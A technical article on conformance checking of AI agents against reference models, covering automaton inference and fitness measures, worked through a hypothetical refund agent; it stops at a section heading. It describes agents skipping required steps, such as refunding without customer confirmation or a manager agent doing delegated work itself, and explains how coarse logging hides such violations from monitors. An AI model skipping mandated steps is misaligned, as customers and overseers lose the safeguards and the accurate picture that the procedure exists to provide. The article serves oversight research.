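# Conformance checking between observed AI behavior and an intended reference model

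## What is compared: recorded runs, inferred models and reference models

Conformance checking compares a system's recorded behavior with a formal description of what its designers or owners intended it to do. It produces a list of differences, usually with a number for their overall size. Process analysts developed the method for office procedures such as insurance claims and loan applications, where software logs each step an employee completes. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by exchanging messages with a person and calling software tools.

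An agent's log looks much like a log of a clerk's work, but the processes that produce them are quite different. An office procedure has a short list of steps and a limited number of paths through them, while a language model picks each action based on the entire conversation so far, and partly at random. It is an open question whether measures built for office procedures still mean the same thing for agents, and the answer depends partly on which two things an analyst compares.

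### Origins in software testing and auditing

Part of the idea comes from conformance testing in software engineering, where an engineer runs a program and judges whether its reactions satisfy a specification. A specification is a formal object and a running program is not, so no formal relation can hold between them directly. To give the judgment a mathematical meaning, Tretmans (1999), in *Testing Concurrent Systems*, assumes that for every program under test there exists a formal model that would react to every test in exactly the same way. This assumption, called the test hypothesis, doesn't require anyone to know the model. It is easy to accept for a simple communication protocol but harder to accept for a language-model agent, since a faithful model might need a separate state for every possible conversation.

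Tretmans also separates testing, where the engineer controls the environment and chooses the experiments, from monitoring, where the engineer only observes. Running an agent benchmark is testing in this sense. Analyzing the log of a deployed service is monitoring, and the log contains only the situations that happened to come up in use. Even in testing, telling every conforming program from every non-conforming one usually requires infinitely many tests. Engineers therefore settle for tests in which a failure reliably shows non-conformance but a pass is only weak evidence of conformance.

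Measuring the size of the gap is also an old practice. In *Software Process Validation* (1999), Cook and Wolf studied how teams of programmers departed from their official development process. They treated each execution as a stream of events and counted the events that were missing or extra compared with the stream the process model predicted. They argued that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information about work that is full of exceptions. A discrepancy may mean that people ignored the model or that the model never described the work properly, and they left the engineer to decide which.

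Conformance checking also has roots in auditing. In *Conformance Testing*, Rozinat and van der Aalst noted that business software such as SAP R/3 kept transaction logs, and that its makers also supplied "reference models" of the processes it supported. In a longer paper, *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, they linked the need to compare logs with models to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting that increased the demand for auditing systems. They distinguish prescriptive models, which set out how people should do the work, from descriptive models, which only try to capture how people do it. A mismatch between log and model counts against the worker if the model is prescriptive; otherwise it counts against the model.

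### The basic terms, and a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. Its designers care about five steps: the agent verifies the customer's identity (v), looks up the order (l), gets the customer's confirmation (c), issues the refund (r) or escalates the case to a human (e). The raw record of a run contains many messages and tool calls. An abstraction function maps that record to a sequence of these letters, such as v-l-c-r.

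The resulting list of steps, in order, is a trace. An event log is a collection of traces in which the same trace may occur many times. The shop's log holds 1,000 runs:

| Trace | Runs | What happened | Does the reference model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-l-c-r | 760 | verified, looked up, confirmed, refunded | yes |
| v-l-e | 190 | verified, looked up, escalated | yes |
| v-l-r | 40 | refunded without the customer's confirmation | no |
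| l-v-c-r | 10 | looked up the order before verifying identity | no |

The reference model formally describes the intended behavior. Here it allows only v-l-c-r, with probability 0.8, and v-l-e, with probability 0.2.

A transition system is a set of states joined by labeled steps. For the refund agent, step v leads from the starting state to a second state, and step l leads from there to a third. From the third state, the agent can take either c followed by r, or e.

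A Petri net describes the same procedure with tokens in "places". A step can occur when each of its input places holds a token. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. After l, a single token lies in a place that feeds both c and e, so whichever occurs first removes the token and prevents the other. Petri nets are most useful where steps can run in parallel. Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that five parallel tasks can occur in 120 different orders, and a net covers all of them without listing any. If the shop did not care whether v or l came first, a small change to the net would allow either order, and the 10 swapped runs would conform.

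A Markov chain adds probabilities to a transition system, and the probability of each step depends only on the present state. In the refund reference, the state after v and l leads to c with probability 0.8 and to e with probability 0.2, and every other step is certain. The probability of a trace is the product of its step probabilities, so v-l-c-r has probability 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it chooses its next action given what has happened so far. Nobody can read this rule off a language model, but the log gives evidence about it. In 990 runs the agent began with v and l. It then asked for confirmation in 760 of them, escalated in 190 and went straight to the refund in 40. The agent therefore skipped confirmation for a refund in about 4 percent of these runs, but its chance of doing so may differ greatly from one run to another.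 For example, all 40 skips may have come from impatient customers who demanded their money at once, and the agent may nearly always skip confirmation with such customers. The log can't show whether this is so, because v and l do not record the customer's mood, although every word the customer writes is an input to the policy.

An inferred model is the same kind of model as the reference, but an analyst or an algorithm builds it from the traces. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), for instance, extracts compact finite-state machines (transition systems with finitely many states) from the runs of language-model agents. Any such model generalizes beyond the log, sometimes incorrectly. For example, a crude model might remember only the latest step and permit every succession of two steps that occurs somewhere in the log. Some runs begin with l, and in others r comes directly after l, so this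 model allows the trace l-r, a refund with neither an identity check nor a confirmation, even though none of the 1,000 runs contains it.

### Three comparisons that share one name

#### A log with a reference model

Conformance checking in its original sense needs an event log and a model of the intended process (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*). The model is often harder to get. Rehse and colleagues list the dependence on process models, which may not exist, among the reasons companies still make little use of the method.

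A log can differ from a model by containing behavior the model forbids or by lacking behavior the model permits. *Complete and Interpretable Conformance Checking of Business Processes*, by García-Bañuelos, van Beest and colleagues, gives the example of a loan procedure in which two checks on the applicant precede the decision. In the log, some applications went through with only one of the checks, which the model forbids. The model also has a loop in which the bank asks the applicant for more information, but no application in the log entered it. The refund log differs from its model only by containing forbidden behavior, since both permitted traces occur in it.

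Behavior that the model allows but the log lacks is weak evidence, because some permitted orders of steps are unlikely and a log of ordinary length will miss them. Forbidden behavior in the log is stronger evidence, provided that the log is a fair record. Cook and Wolf warn that the collected data show only part of the execution, because some activities produce no event. If the shop's customers can also confirm by telephone and nobody logs the calls, some of the 40 v-l-r runs may have been proper.

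The events in the log must also be matched to the tasks in the model before an analyst can compare the two. Rozinat and van der Aalst assume that the analyst first removes every event that corresponds to no task. They justify this as a way to remove error codes and status messages, but concede that it may cause problems where workers can add extra activities to a case. Agents with a broad set of tools can also add such activities. If the refund agent also changed the customer's delivery address, and the address tool had no letter assigned to it, the trace would still be v-l-c-r. Fitness (the degree to which the model allows the observed behavior) and alignment (the closest matching of a trace to a run of the model) don't account for events removed in this way.

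#### An inferred model with a reference model

Both inputs here are models, and the log is used only to build one of them. The analyst also needs a mapping between the two models' elements. Unlike the older comparison, the method in *Tool-Assisted Conformance Checking to Reference Process Models* (Rumpe, Stachon and colleagues, 2025) checks whether all legal executions of a concrete model conform to the reference, including executions that have never taken place. In the paper's example, a reference process for scientific writing requires an author to finish the introduction, main part and conclusion before the review. A more detailed process for writing a thesis contains one wrong symbol, which lets the work move on as soon as a single part is ready. The comparison finds this error before anyone has followed the process.

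People drew both models in that example. For an AI agent, the concrete model must be inferred, and any errors in it are then counted as the agent's. Using the crude model above, for example, would wrongly attribute l-r to the refund agent.

The comparison is formally based on refinement, where model A refines model B if every trace of A is also a trace of B. Rumpe and colleagues loosen this definition to let the concrete model contain extra steps, as long as it preserves the dependencies of the reference. A refund agent that sends an apology between l and c conforms under the looser definition but not under the strict one. Neither definition accounts for probability. An agent that verified, looked up the order and then escalated every case would still refine the refund reference, because no individual run breaks a rule, even though the shop expects four out of five cases to end in a refund.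 Detecting such an agent requires a distance between probabilistic models, or at least between the frequencies of their traces.

Rumpe and colleagues note that comparing Petri nets by their traces is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. Tools avoid this problem by translating process models into finite state machines, whose size can grow exponentially with the number of parallel steps.

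#### A written rule with a judged transcript

The inputs in this case are a rule in ordinary language, the full transcript of a run, and a judge, which is usually another language model. No one has to model the whole procedure or reduce the conversation to letters. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's own instructions. For one airline-service run, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions. Further calls to the language model then score the transcript against these rules. Human annotators reviewed 13 violations that the judge had flagged and upheld all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the study does not measure how much the scores would vary if the same judge read the same transcripts again.

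A judge and a trace comparison can reach different verdicts, and either one may report a violation that the other doesn't. Suppose a customer's opening message already says "yes, I confirm, please refund order 12". The agent skips the confirmation step c, so the trace is v-l-r and the comparison reports a violation where a reasonable judge might see none. Now suppose the agent asks for confirmation, the customer replies "how much would that be?", and the agent pays the refund. The abstraction function may well record v-l-c-r, in which case the comparison would report no violation even though the customer never confirmed.

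Some researchers keep the separate rules but check them without a judge. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and a program checks the formula against the agent's tool calls. The refund rule would be that no r occurs unless c has occurred first. The program always gives the same verdict on the same run, which is an advantage over a judge, but somebody has to write a further check for everything else that matters, such as whether the agent quoted the right amount. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks, uses a program to check the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model to judge the wording.

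### Why a success rate does not answer the question

Developers mostly evaluate agents by whether the task ended well. Suppose that in all 40 v-l-r runs the customer was entitled to the refund and the agent paid the correct amount, and that the other 960 runs also ended as they should. The success rate is 100 percent. It would be the same if the agent had asked for confirmation in those 40 runs too, so it doesn't show whether the agent always asks. A lower rate wouldn't show that the agent skipped a step, since an agent can follow v-l-c-r in order and still send the money to the wrong card.

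Yu and colleagues give an example from banking. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorized payment and leave identical records, but only one tells the customer that the bank requires written confirmation, a notice that a US regulation requires. Across 840 runs by seven language models, 69.3 percent reached the correct final state, but only 13.8 percent also followed the required process, so about four in five runs that reached the correct state broke at least one requirement. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on tau-bench, a widely used test with simulated airline and retail customers, and found violations in 27 to 78 percent of the successes the benchmark reported.

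These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one failed requirement of any severity fails the run. Sharma and colleagues found a violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score for outcome. But across all of that model's runs, 449 of 723 violations were cases where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Few shops would worry much about that, but an unconfirmed refund is more serious, and omissions of this general kind are common. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark built around procedural manuals, 76 percent of 10,895 failed checks occurred because the agent never made a required tool call or because a step that an ordering rule depended on was missing.

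## Building a model of an AI system from its recorded runs

A transcript of an agent's run contains messages and tool calls, but no states or transitions. To compare a model of the agent with the reference model, an analyst first has to infer a finite model from the runs. This means deciding which events count as the same step, arranging the resulting traces in a tree, and merging the parts of the tree that seem to behave alike. Merging can add behavior that the agent never showed, and grouping events carelessly can hide some of what happened in the runs.

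### Choosing the steps

An abstraction function is usually a short list of rules. *Automata from Agent Traces* names a step after the tool the agent calls. If there is no tool call, it uses an action tag or a command in the message, and if there is neither, it uses the sender and the type of message. For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, the rules sorted 175 commands into seven categories. Adding the message type gave 24 named steps.

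Event names in the log need enough detail to show whatever the reference model forbids. In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David ran a team of three agents 290 times on one short calculation. The instructions told the manager agent to delegate all the arithmetic, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. The log showed this only because each entry recorded which agent made the call as well as which tool it used.

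The refund agent shows how a violation can disappear from the log. Suppose the analyst treats looking up the order (l) and getting the customer's confirmation (c) as one activity, "checking the details", and labels both l. Suppose also that the logging software records consecutive identical steps as one. The proper trace v-l-c-r then becomes v-l-r, which is also the trace of a refund without confirmation. The log now holds 800 identical refund traces, 760 from proper refunds and 40 from improper ones. The reference model, translated in the same way, allows all of them, and no distance measure can separate the two groups.

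If the software keeps repeated steps, a proper refund becomes v-l-l-r, which a strict comparison can still distinguish from v-l-r. But a model that tracks only the latest step will learn that either l or r can follow l, so it will accept both sequences.

A good fit does not show that the abstraction is good enough. *Automata from Agent Traces* also tested a version for SWE-agent with only two step names, based on who sent each message, and its automaton replayed unseen runs with a fitness of 1.000. Coarse steps are easy to fit because they distinguish so little. For conformance checking, choosing the step names from the reference model before looking at the log is safer, so that any two actions the rules treat differently get different names. Actions that the reference model doesn't mention, such as a change of delivery address, should get a name of their own too.

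### The prefix tree

Most algorithms that infer automata from traces begin by building a prefix tree. The algorithm starts from an empty root and follows each trace in turn, adding a new state wherever the trace leaves the existing paths. It also counts how many runs follow each branch.

In the refund log, 990 runs go from the root to v and then to l, where the tree branches to c, e and r. The other 10 runs form a separate branch, l-v-c-r. The whole tree has 11 states and accepts only the four observed traces and their prefixes.

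A prefix tree therefore records the observed runs exactly but is a poor model of the system. The 2,000 SWE-agent runs took 1,730 different paths, so a tree built from them would reject almost every new run as a deviation. To accept plausible new runs, an algorithm has to merge some of the tree's states, treating them as the same state.

### Rules for merging states

The simplest rule, called last-activity merging, merges all states that the agent reaches by the same step. *Automata from Agent Traces* uses this rule. For the refund log, it gives six states, one for the start and one for each letter. The result is the crude model from the previous section that allowed l-r. This model also allows v-c-r, a refund without looking up the order, because c followed v in the swapped runs.

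Its algorithm then deletes any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. This removes noise but can also remove a rare violation. If the shop's log had contained one unconfirmed refund instead of 40, the inferred model would have had no transition from l to r, and comparing it with the reference would not have revealed the skipped step.

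A different rule, k-tails, merges two states if the same sequences of k steps can follow both. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) describes k-tails as the classic algorithm for inferring automata from program traces, and notes that later variants typically keep the prefix tree and change only the condition for merging. With k = 1, the refund log gives seven states. The states after v-l-c and l-v-c merge because only r can follow either, and all the endings merge as well. The resulting model allows exactly the four observed traces.

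With a larger k, fewer states count as equivalent, so the inferred model has more of them. In *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022), the average size of an inferred model grew from 258 states at k = 2 to about 1,311 at k = 8. Models inferred from agent runs grow in the same way. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, k-tails produced 38 states at k = 1 and 732 at k = 2. Fitness on unseen runs fell from 0.973 to 0.773 because the larger models overfit the runs they were built from.

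Neither rule takes account of how often each step occurs. Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, does. Suppose the runs visit one state n₁ times and continue with a given step f₁ times, and the corresponding numbers for another state are n₂ and f₂. Alergia treats the two states as compatible if, for every possible next step,

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

and if the states that follow them are compatible in the same way. The analyst chooses ε between 0 and 1, and a smaller ε makes merging easier.

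In the refund log, the state after v-l has 990 visits, and 76.8 percent of them continue with c. The state after l-v has only 10 visits, all of which continue with c. The gap is 0.232. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.473, so Alergia merges the two into a single state that means "verified and looked up, in either order". The merge is sensible, but it also lets runs that start with l-v skip confirmation, so the model now allows l-v-r, which never happened. If there had been 100 swapped runs instead of 10, all with a confirmation, the right-hand side would have been 0.179 and Alergia would have kept the states separate.

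| Model of the refund log | States | Traces it allows that never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 11 | none |
| Last-activity merging | 6 | l-r, v-c-r, v-l-v-l-r and many others |
| k-tails with k = 1 | 7 | none |
| Alergia with ε = 0.05 | 6 | l-v-r and l-v-e |

Alergia thus merges states by default and separates them only on evidence. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes two states as compatible if there is no evidence against it. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) proves that a test of this kind wrongly separates two identical states with a probability below twice the chosen error level. Avoiding a wrong merge, however, depends on having enough data. This is a problem for conformance checking because rare misbehavior tends to lead to rarely visited states, which Alergia will often merge with ordinary ones.

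The test also has statistical weaknesses. According to *FlexFringe* (2022), Alergia tests each pair of merged states independently, which can keep apart states that belong together. One remedy is a likelihood-ratio test of the whole merge. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) notes that the test assumes independent samples, but the samples are no longer independent if an algorithm compares states after merging some of them.

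### What recorded runs cannot settle

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no merging rule, however many runs it is given, can recover the exact set of possible traces for every finite automaton from positive examples alone. A positive example here is any trace the agent produced, even if it behaved badly, so the 40 unconfirmed refunds count. Logs contain no negative examples, which would be traces the agent could never produce.

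*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof that also works for the refund agent. Let L₁ be the behavior of an agent that asks for confirmation at most once before a refund, L₂ that of an agent that asks at most twice, and so on. Let L∞ be the behavior of an agent that may ask any number of times. A finite automaton can describe each of these behaviors.

Suppose a learning algorithm receives runs from L₁ until it settles on L₁, then receives runs from L₂ until it settles on L₂, and so on. If it keeps changing its answer forever, it has failed to learn L∞, since every run it received also belongs to L∞. If it stops at some Lₙ, it will fail when the runs come from the next larger set. If it switches to L∞ while still receiving runs from Lₙ, the runs can keep coming from Lₙ forever, and its answer remains wrong.

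The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, whatever its memory or strategy, so using a language model to infer the automaton would not avoid it. It rules out a guarantee that covers all finite automata at once. Johnson stresses that it doesn't make any single one unlearnable, since an algorithm that always gives the same answer "learns" that answer.

One way around this problem is to consider fewer candidate models. With five letters, a model that remembers only the latest step has 30 possible transitions, so there are at most 2³⁰ such models and no endless sequence of larger ones. Enough runs will reveal every transition that occurs. The method in *Automata from Agent Traces* is guaranteed to converge for this reason, but it converges to a record of which steps directly follow which. The paper acknowledges that this record is not the process that generates the runs.

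Another way is to use frequencies, as Alergia does. It assumes that the runs are independent random samples from a fixed probabilistic machine with finitely many states, whereas Gold's learner must succeed whatever order the examples arrive in. Mao and colleagues show that, under assumptions of this kind, their version of Alergia recovers the machine's structure, up to bisimulation, as the amount of data grows without limit.

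A language-model agent is probably not such a machine. The exact set of its possible traces may not even be a useful target, since a language model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any continuation. That set could therefore include nearly every sequence of steps, including forbidden ones. It is more useful to ask how often the forbidden sequences occur.

### Twelve collections of agent runs

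*Automata from Agent Traces* applied last-activity merging to twelve public datasets, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. The rule always produces one state more than there are step names, and the abstraction functions had supplied between 6 and 42 names, so the automata had between 7 and 43 states. Their small size is therefore not evidence that the agents were simple. The main finding was that fitness on unseen runs was at least 0.997 on every dataset, so nearly every pair of consecutive steps in a new run had already occurred in an old one.

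An automaton that accepted everything would also score well on fitness, so the study tested what the automata reject. On the study's eight labeled datasets of real runs, the automata rejected all random sequences of steps and at least 99.9 percent of real runs whose steps had been shuffled. Shuffled runs are easy to reject, however, because one unfamiliar pair of steps is enough and a long run contains many pairs.

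Single edits are a harder test, and deletions were generally the hardest to detect. The automata rejected 97 or 98 percent of deletions on the coding datasets, but only 80 percent on the retail tasks of tau2-bench, 77 percent on the airline tasks and 61 percent on the telecom tasks. A skipped confirmation would appear in a trace as a deleted step. The refund automaton detects none of the single-step deletions from v-l-c-r, because each remaining pair of steps occurs somewhere in the log and a run may stop in any state.

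The study also ran three standard process miners, programs that infer Petri nets from event logs. The Alpha Miner's nets could replay little of the behavior. The Heuristic Miner and the Inductive Miner had fitness close to 1, but their average precision (roughly, how little unobserved behavior a model allows) was only 0.45 and 0.25. These two miners tend to produce nets that permit the steps in almost any order. The comparison with the automata is not quite fair, because conformance-checking software measured the miners' precision, while the automata were scored on rejecting invented traces.

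How many runs does such an automaton need? If a transition occurs in a fraction p of all runs, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e⁻ᴺᵖ. With r transitions that are all at least this common, the probability of missing any of them is at most r × e⁻ᴺᵖ. To keep this below δ, the analyst needs

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, with r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 693 runs. Runs in a real log are not fully independent, which raised the number needed by about 11 percent on average.

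The analyst has to assume a value for p, and the bound doesn't cover anything rarer. For a forbidden step that occurs in one run in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 69,000 runs. The simpler rule that Fournier and colleagues use requires 299 runs at p = 0.01 even to see one particular branch at least once with 95 percent confidence. The proof of the larger bound also leaves out the filter that deletes transitions seen only once, and with that filter on, one sighting is usually not enough.

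### One automaton for four language models

*Automata from Agent Traces* reports that a single automaton replayed the tau2-bench runs of each of four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with a fitness of 1.000. The paper takes this as evidence that the shape of an agent's behavior depends more on the software around the model than on the model itself.

The score of 1.000 adds little support for this claim. The automaton was built from the traces of all four models, and last-activity merging preserves every trace except what the filter removes. To pass, a new run only needs each pair of consecutive steps to have appeared in some earlier run by any of the four models. Every state accepts, so a run that stops halfway also passes. In the same study, a different algorithm produced a single-state automaton that accepts every sequence of known steps, and it also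 scored 1.000.

A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was then 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. These still-high values suggest that the models share most of their transitions. The surrounding software forces some of these transitions, since the result of a tool call always follows the call. The few percent that don't fit could easily include the steps an auditor cares about.

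Across the datasets, fitness also distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. On tau2-bench, automata built separately from successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often each transition occurred. A classifier that used these frequencies, together with details such as message length and error rates, ranked a failed and a successful run in the right order about 94 percent of the time on the telecom tasks. So an automaton without probabilities may be a poor way to tell good agents from bad ones, even if it describes both accurately.

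### How much memory the model needs

Adding probabilities to an automaton makes it a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is called the Markov assumption. If the state is just the agent's latest step, the assumption means that earlier steps don't affect what the agent does next. This can be tested by measuring how much earlier steps reduce uncertainty about the next one. In the SWE-agent data, the average uncertainty was 2.16 bits without any context, 1.06 bits given the latest step, 0.80 bits given the latest two, and 0.79 bits given the latest three. The latest step provides most of the information, but adding the one before it removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty.

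In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Tran-Truong and Le build such tests into a procedure called TraceToChain. It first turns each step into a list of numbers that records, for example, the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps. It chooses the number of groups by silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own group and far from the others. Each group becomes a state of a Markov chain, and two final states stand for success and failure.

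TraceToChain estimates the probabilities by counting transitions and adding one to every count. With m groups, the probability of moving from state i to state j is (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(cᵢ + m + 2), where cᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j and cᵢ is the number of all moves out of i. This smoothing gives every move a nonzero probability, even one that was never observed. If the five refund steps were the states, an immediate refund after the identity check would have a probability of 1/1,007, even though it never happened in 1,000 opportunities. An analyst therefore can't use the chain to check whether the agent ever takes a forbidden step. For rare steps, the estimate may come mostly from the added one.

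TraceToChain then checks the chain in two ways. First, it compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next step depends on the latest two states. The second-order chain always fits the data at least as well, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. Second, it uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether successful runs take as many steps as the chain predicts. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both checks.

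Simulations show why both tests are necessary. On 15 collections of traces from a known second-order chain, the run-length test never rejected the incorrect first-order model, while the memory comparison rejected it every time. On 30 collections from a true first-order chain, the combined check accepted the first-order model every time. In conformance checking, the length test also misses errors that change only the order of steps. For example, a refund agent that pays before asking for confirmation takes as many steps as one that asks first.

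Tran-Truong and Le also tried the whole procedure on simulated versions of seven agent frameworks. They generated 400 traces for each, fitted a chain to half of them and tested it on the rest. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053, and the lowest p-value in the length test was 0.776, which is far from rejection. But the traces came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one but gives no evidence that real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this and leave real trajectories from tau-bench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench for later work.

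Passing the memory comparison on real data would not prove that the model remembers enough, because an agent's decision can depend on something that happened much earlier. For example, a customer's impatient opening message may lead the refund agent to skip confirmation many steps later, and remembering two letters instead of one won't capture that. Mao and colleagues' version of Alergia partly solves this problem by inferring a Markov decision process, which assigns no probabilities to outside inputs and predicts only the system's response to each one. With the customer's tone as an input, a change in the mix of customers would no longer look like a change in the agent. However, the method assumes that every input occurs repeatedly, and the log of a deployed service may contain very few of the inputs that cause trouble.

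### Letting a language model choose the steps

Writing an abstraction function by hand for every new agent is slow. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. The model reads the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses they produce. It then merges categories with similar meanings and assigns every step of every run to a pair of categories. The Alergia algorithm infers a Markov chain from the labeled runs.

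Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that this requires less than TraceToChain does, because the named steps need not satisfy the Markov assumption. Alergia can split a step into several states if what follows it depends on what came before. This is right in principle, but the splitting takes data. They used 20 runs of at most 20 turns for each of 12 security-testing tasks, and one of the resulting chains has 57 states, an average of at most about seven steps per state. For two states with seven visits each, the right-hand side of Alergia's test is above 1 at ε = 0.05, so the test would not separate them even if a step always followed one and never followed the other. With so few runs, most of the structure must come from the categories the language model chose.

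Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to guide a smaller language model through the same tasks one step at a time, and its success rate rose from 1.7 to 38.3 percent. The categories were useful for finishing tasks, but an auditor may need different ones. A language model asked for a compact set of labels might well put "look up the order" and "confirm the details with the customer" under one heading, which is the merger of c and l that made 40 violations disappear. In the ATLAS experiments, the same model carried out the steps and labeled them, so a distinction it missed while acting could be missing from the labels too. An auditor using this method could put the reference model's steps in the prompt, forbid the language model to merge them, and check a sample of its labels against the original transcripts.

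## Replay, alignment and precision: the measures of process mining

Once the steps are named and the reference model is written down, an analyst can measure the gap between model and log. Process mining, the field that studies business processes through their event logs, has many measures for this. Most of them assess fitness (how far the model allows the observed behavior) or precision (how far the model avoids allowing behavior that nobody observed). The two best-known ways to compute fitness are token replay and alignment. They give almost the same score on the refund log, but they rank its two kinds of violation in opposite order of severity.

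### Token replay

Token replay, which Rozinat and van der Aalst introduced, runs a trace through the reference model's Petri net one step at a time. The refund net has five places: one at the start, one after each of v, l and c, and one at the end. Replay first puts a token in the start place. Each step takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If the place before a step is empty, the algorithm adds the missing token and continues. At the end of the trace, the algorithm removes one token from the end place, and any tokens still in the net count as remaining.

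The algorithm keeps four counts: tokens produced (P), consumed (C), missing (M) and remaining (R). Fitness is

½(1 − M/C) + ½(1 − R/P).

In v-l-r, the first two steps move the token to the place after l. Step r needs a token in the place after c, which is empty, so the algorithm adds one and counts it as missing. The token left in the place after l counts as remaining. Including the token at the start and its removal at the end, the run produces four tokens and consumes four, so its fitness is ½(1 − ¼) + ½(1 − ¼) = 0.75. The trace l-v-c-r also has one missing and one remaining token, but it is one step longer, so its fitness is 0.8.

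For a whole log, *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) sums each count over all runs before applying the formula. For the refund log, this gives 1 − 50/4,770, or about 0.990.

Replay checks each step only against the tokens currently in the net, so its results can be misleading. Van der Aalst's university, RWTH Aachen, compares replay to finding a restaurant by looking around in the street, and alignment to using a map. Suppose the agent looks up the order too early, then looks it up again after paying the refund (l-v-c-r-l). The early lookup leaves an unused token in the place after v. The second lookup consumes that token, so replay counts it as a proper step, and fitness rises from 0.8 to 0.833 although the agent has made another mistake.

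*Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a related problem called token flooding, in which the added tokens pile up until some places hold more than one. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) reduces the problem by "freezing" superfluous tokens so that later steps can't use them.

The score also depends on how the net is drawn. Adding a second, identical place between c and r in the refund net would not change which traces it allows, but v-l-r would then have two missing tokens, and its fitness would fall from 0.75 to 0.675. Silent transitions, which move tokens without leaving an entry in the log, have a similar effect, so *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* does not pool token fitness across versions of a model with different densities of silent transitions. An analyst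 who compares two agents by replay should use the same net for both.

### Alignments

An alignment matches a trace with a complete run of the model. In a synchronous move, the same step occurs in both the trace and the run. A log-only move is a step that occurs only in the trace, and a model-only move is a step that occurs only in the run. The standard cost function, given by Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, assigns 0 to synchronous moves and silent transitions and 1 to all other moves. The lowest total cost of any alignment measures how far the trace is from the model.

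For v-l-r, the cheapest alignment is:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | v | l | (no step) | r |
| Model | v | l | c | r |

The cost is 1, for the model-only move on c. The cost for l-v-c-r is 2, because an alignment can't swap two steps. It has to delete one and reinsert it in the right place.

Finding an optimal alignment is a shortest-path problem. Each point on the path combines a position in the trace with a state of the model. The trace v-l-r has four positions, counting the start, and the refund net has five states, so there are at most 20 points. A synchronous move advances both the trace and the model, and the other moves advance only one of them. Most tools find the path with A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring every point.

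The analyst turns a cost into a fitness score by dividing it by the worst-case cost and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case, trace and model never agree, so the alignment makes a log-only move for every step in the trace and then model-only moves for the lowest-cost complete run of the model. For the refund net, that run is v-l-e, which costs 3. So v-l-r has fitness 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, and l-v-c-r has fitness 1 − 2/7, or 0.714. By this measure the swapped run is worse than the unconfirmed refund, while replay ranked them the other way round, but neither ranking is based on how much harm each mistake does.

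Over the whole log, the 40 unconfirmed refunds add 40 deviations and the 10 swapped runs add 20, for a total of 60. The worst case is 3,770 deviations for the recorded steps plus 3 for each of the 1,000 runs, or 6,770. Log fitness is 1 − 60/6,770, or about 0.991, yet the agent skipped confirmation in 40 of its 810 refunds, or about 5 percent.

The score is so high because every correct step raises it, including the identity checks and lookups in cases that never led to a refund. If the procedure required 40 more routine steps in every run and the agent completed them all, the fitness of a run with one unconfirmed refund would rise from 0.833 to 0.988. Agent runs are often long, so a fitness of 0.99 may mean much less for an agent than for a clerk with a four-step procedure.

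Much of the number comes from the choice of what to count. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, use two simple baselines, the share of distinct traces that fit and the share of runs that fit. They are the first two rows here:

| Measure applied to the refund log | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of distinct traces the model allows | 0.50 |
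| Share of runs the model allows | 0.95 |
| Token replay | 0.990 |
| Alignment, standard costs | 0.991 |
| Alignment, skipping c costs 2 | 0.985 |
| Alignment, skipping c or adding r costs 10 | 0.970 |

### Making a skipped confirmation cost more

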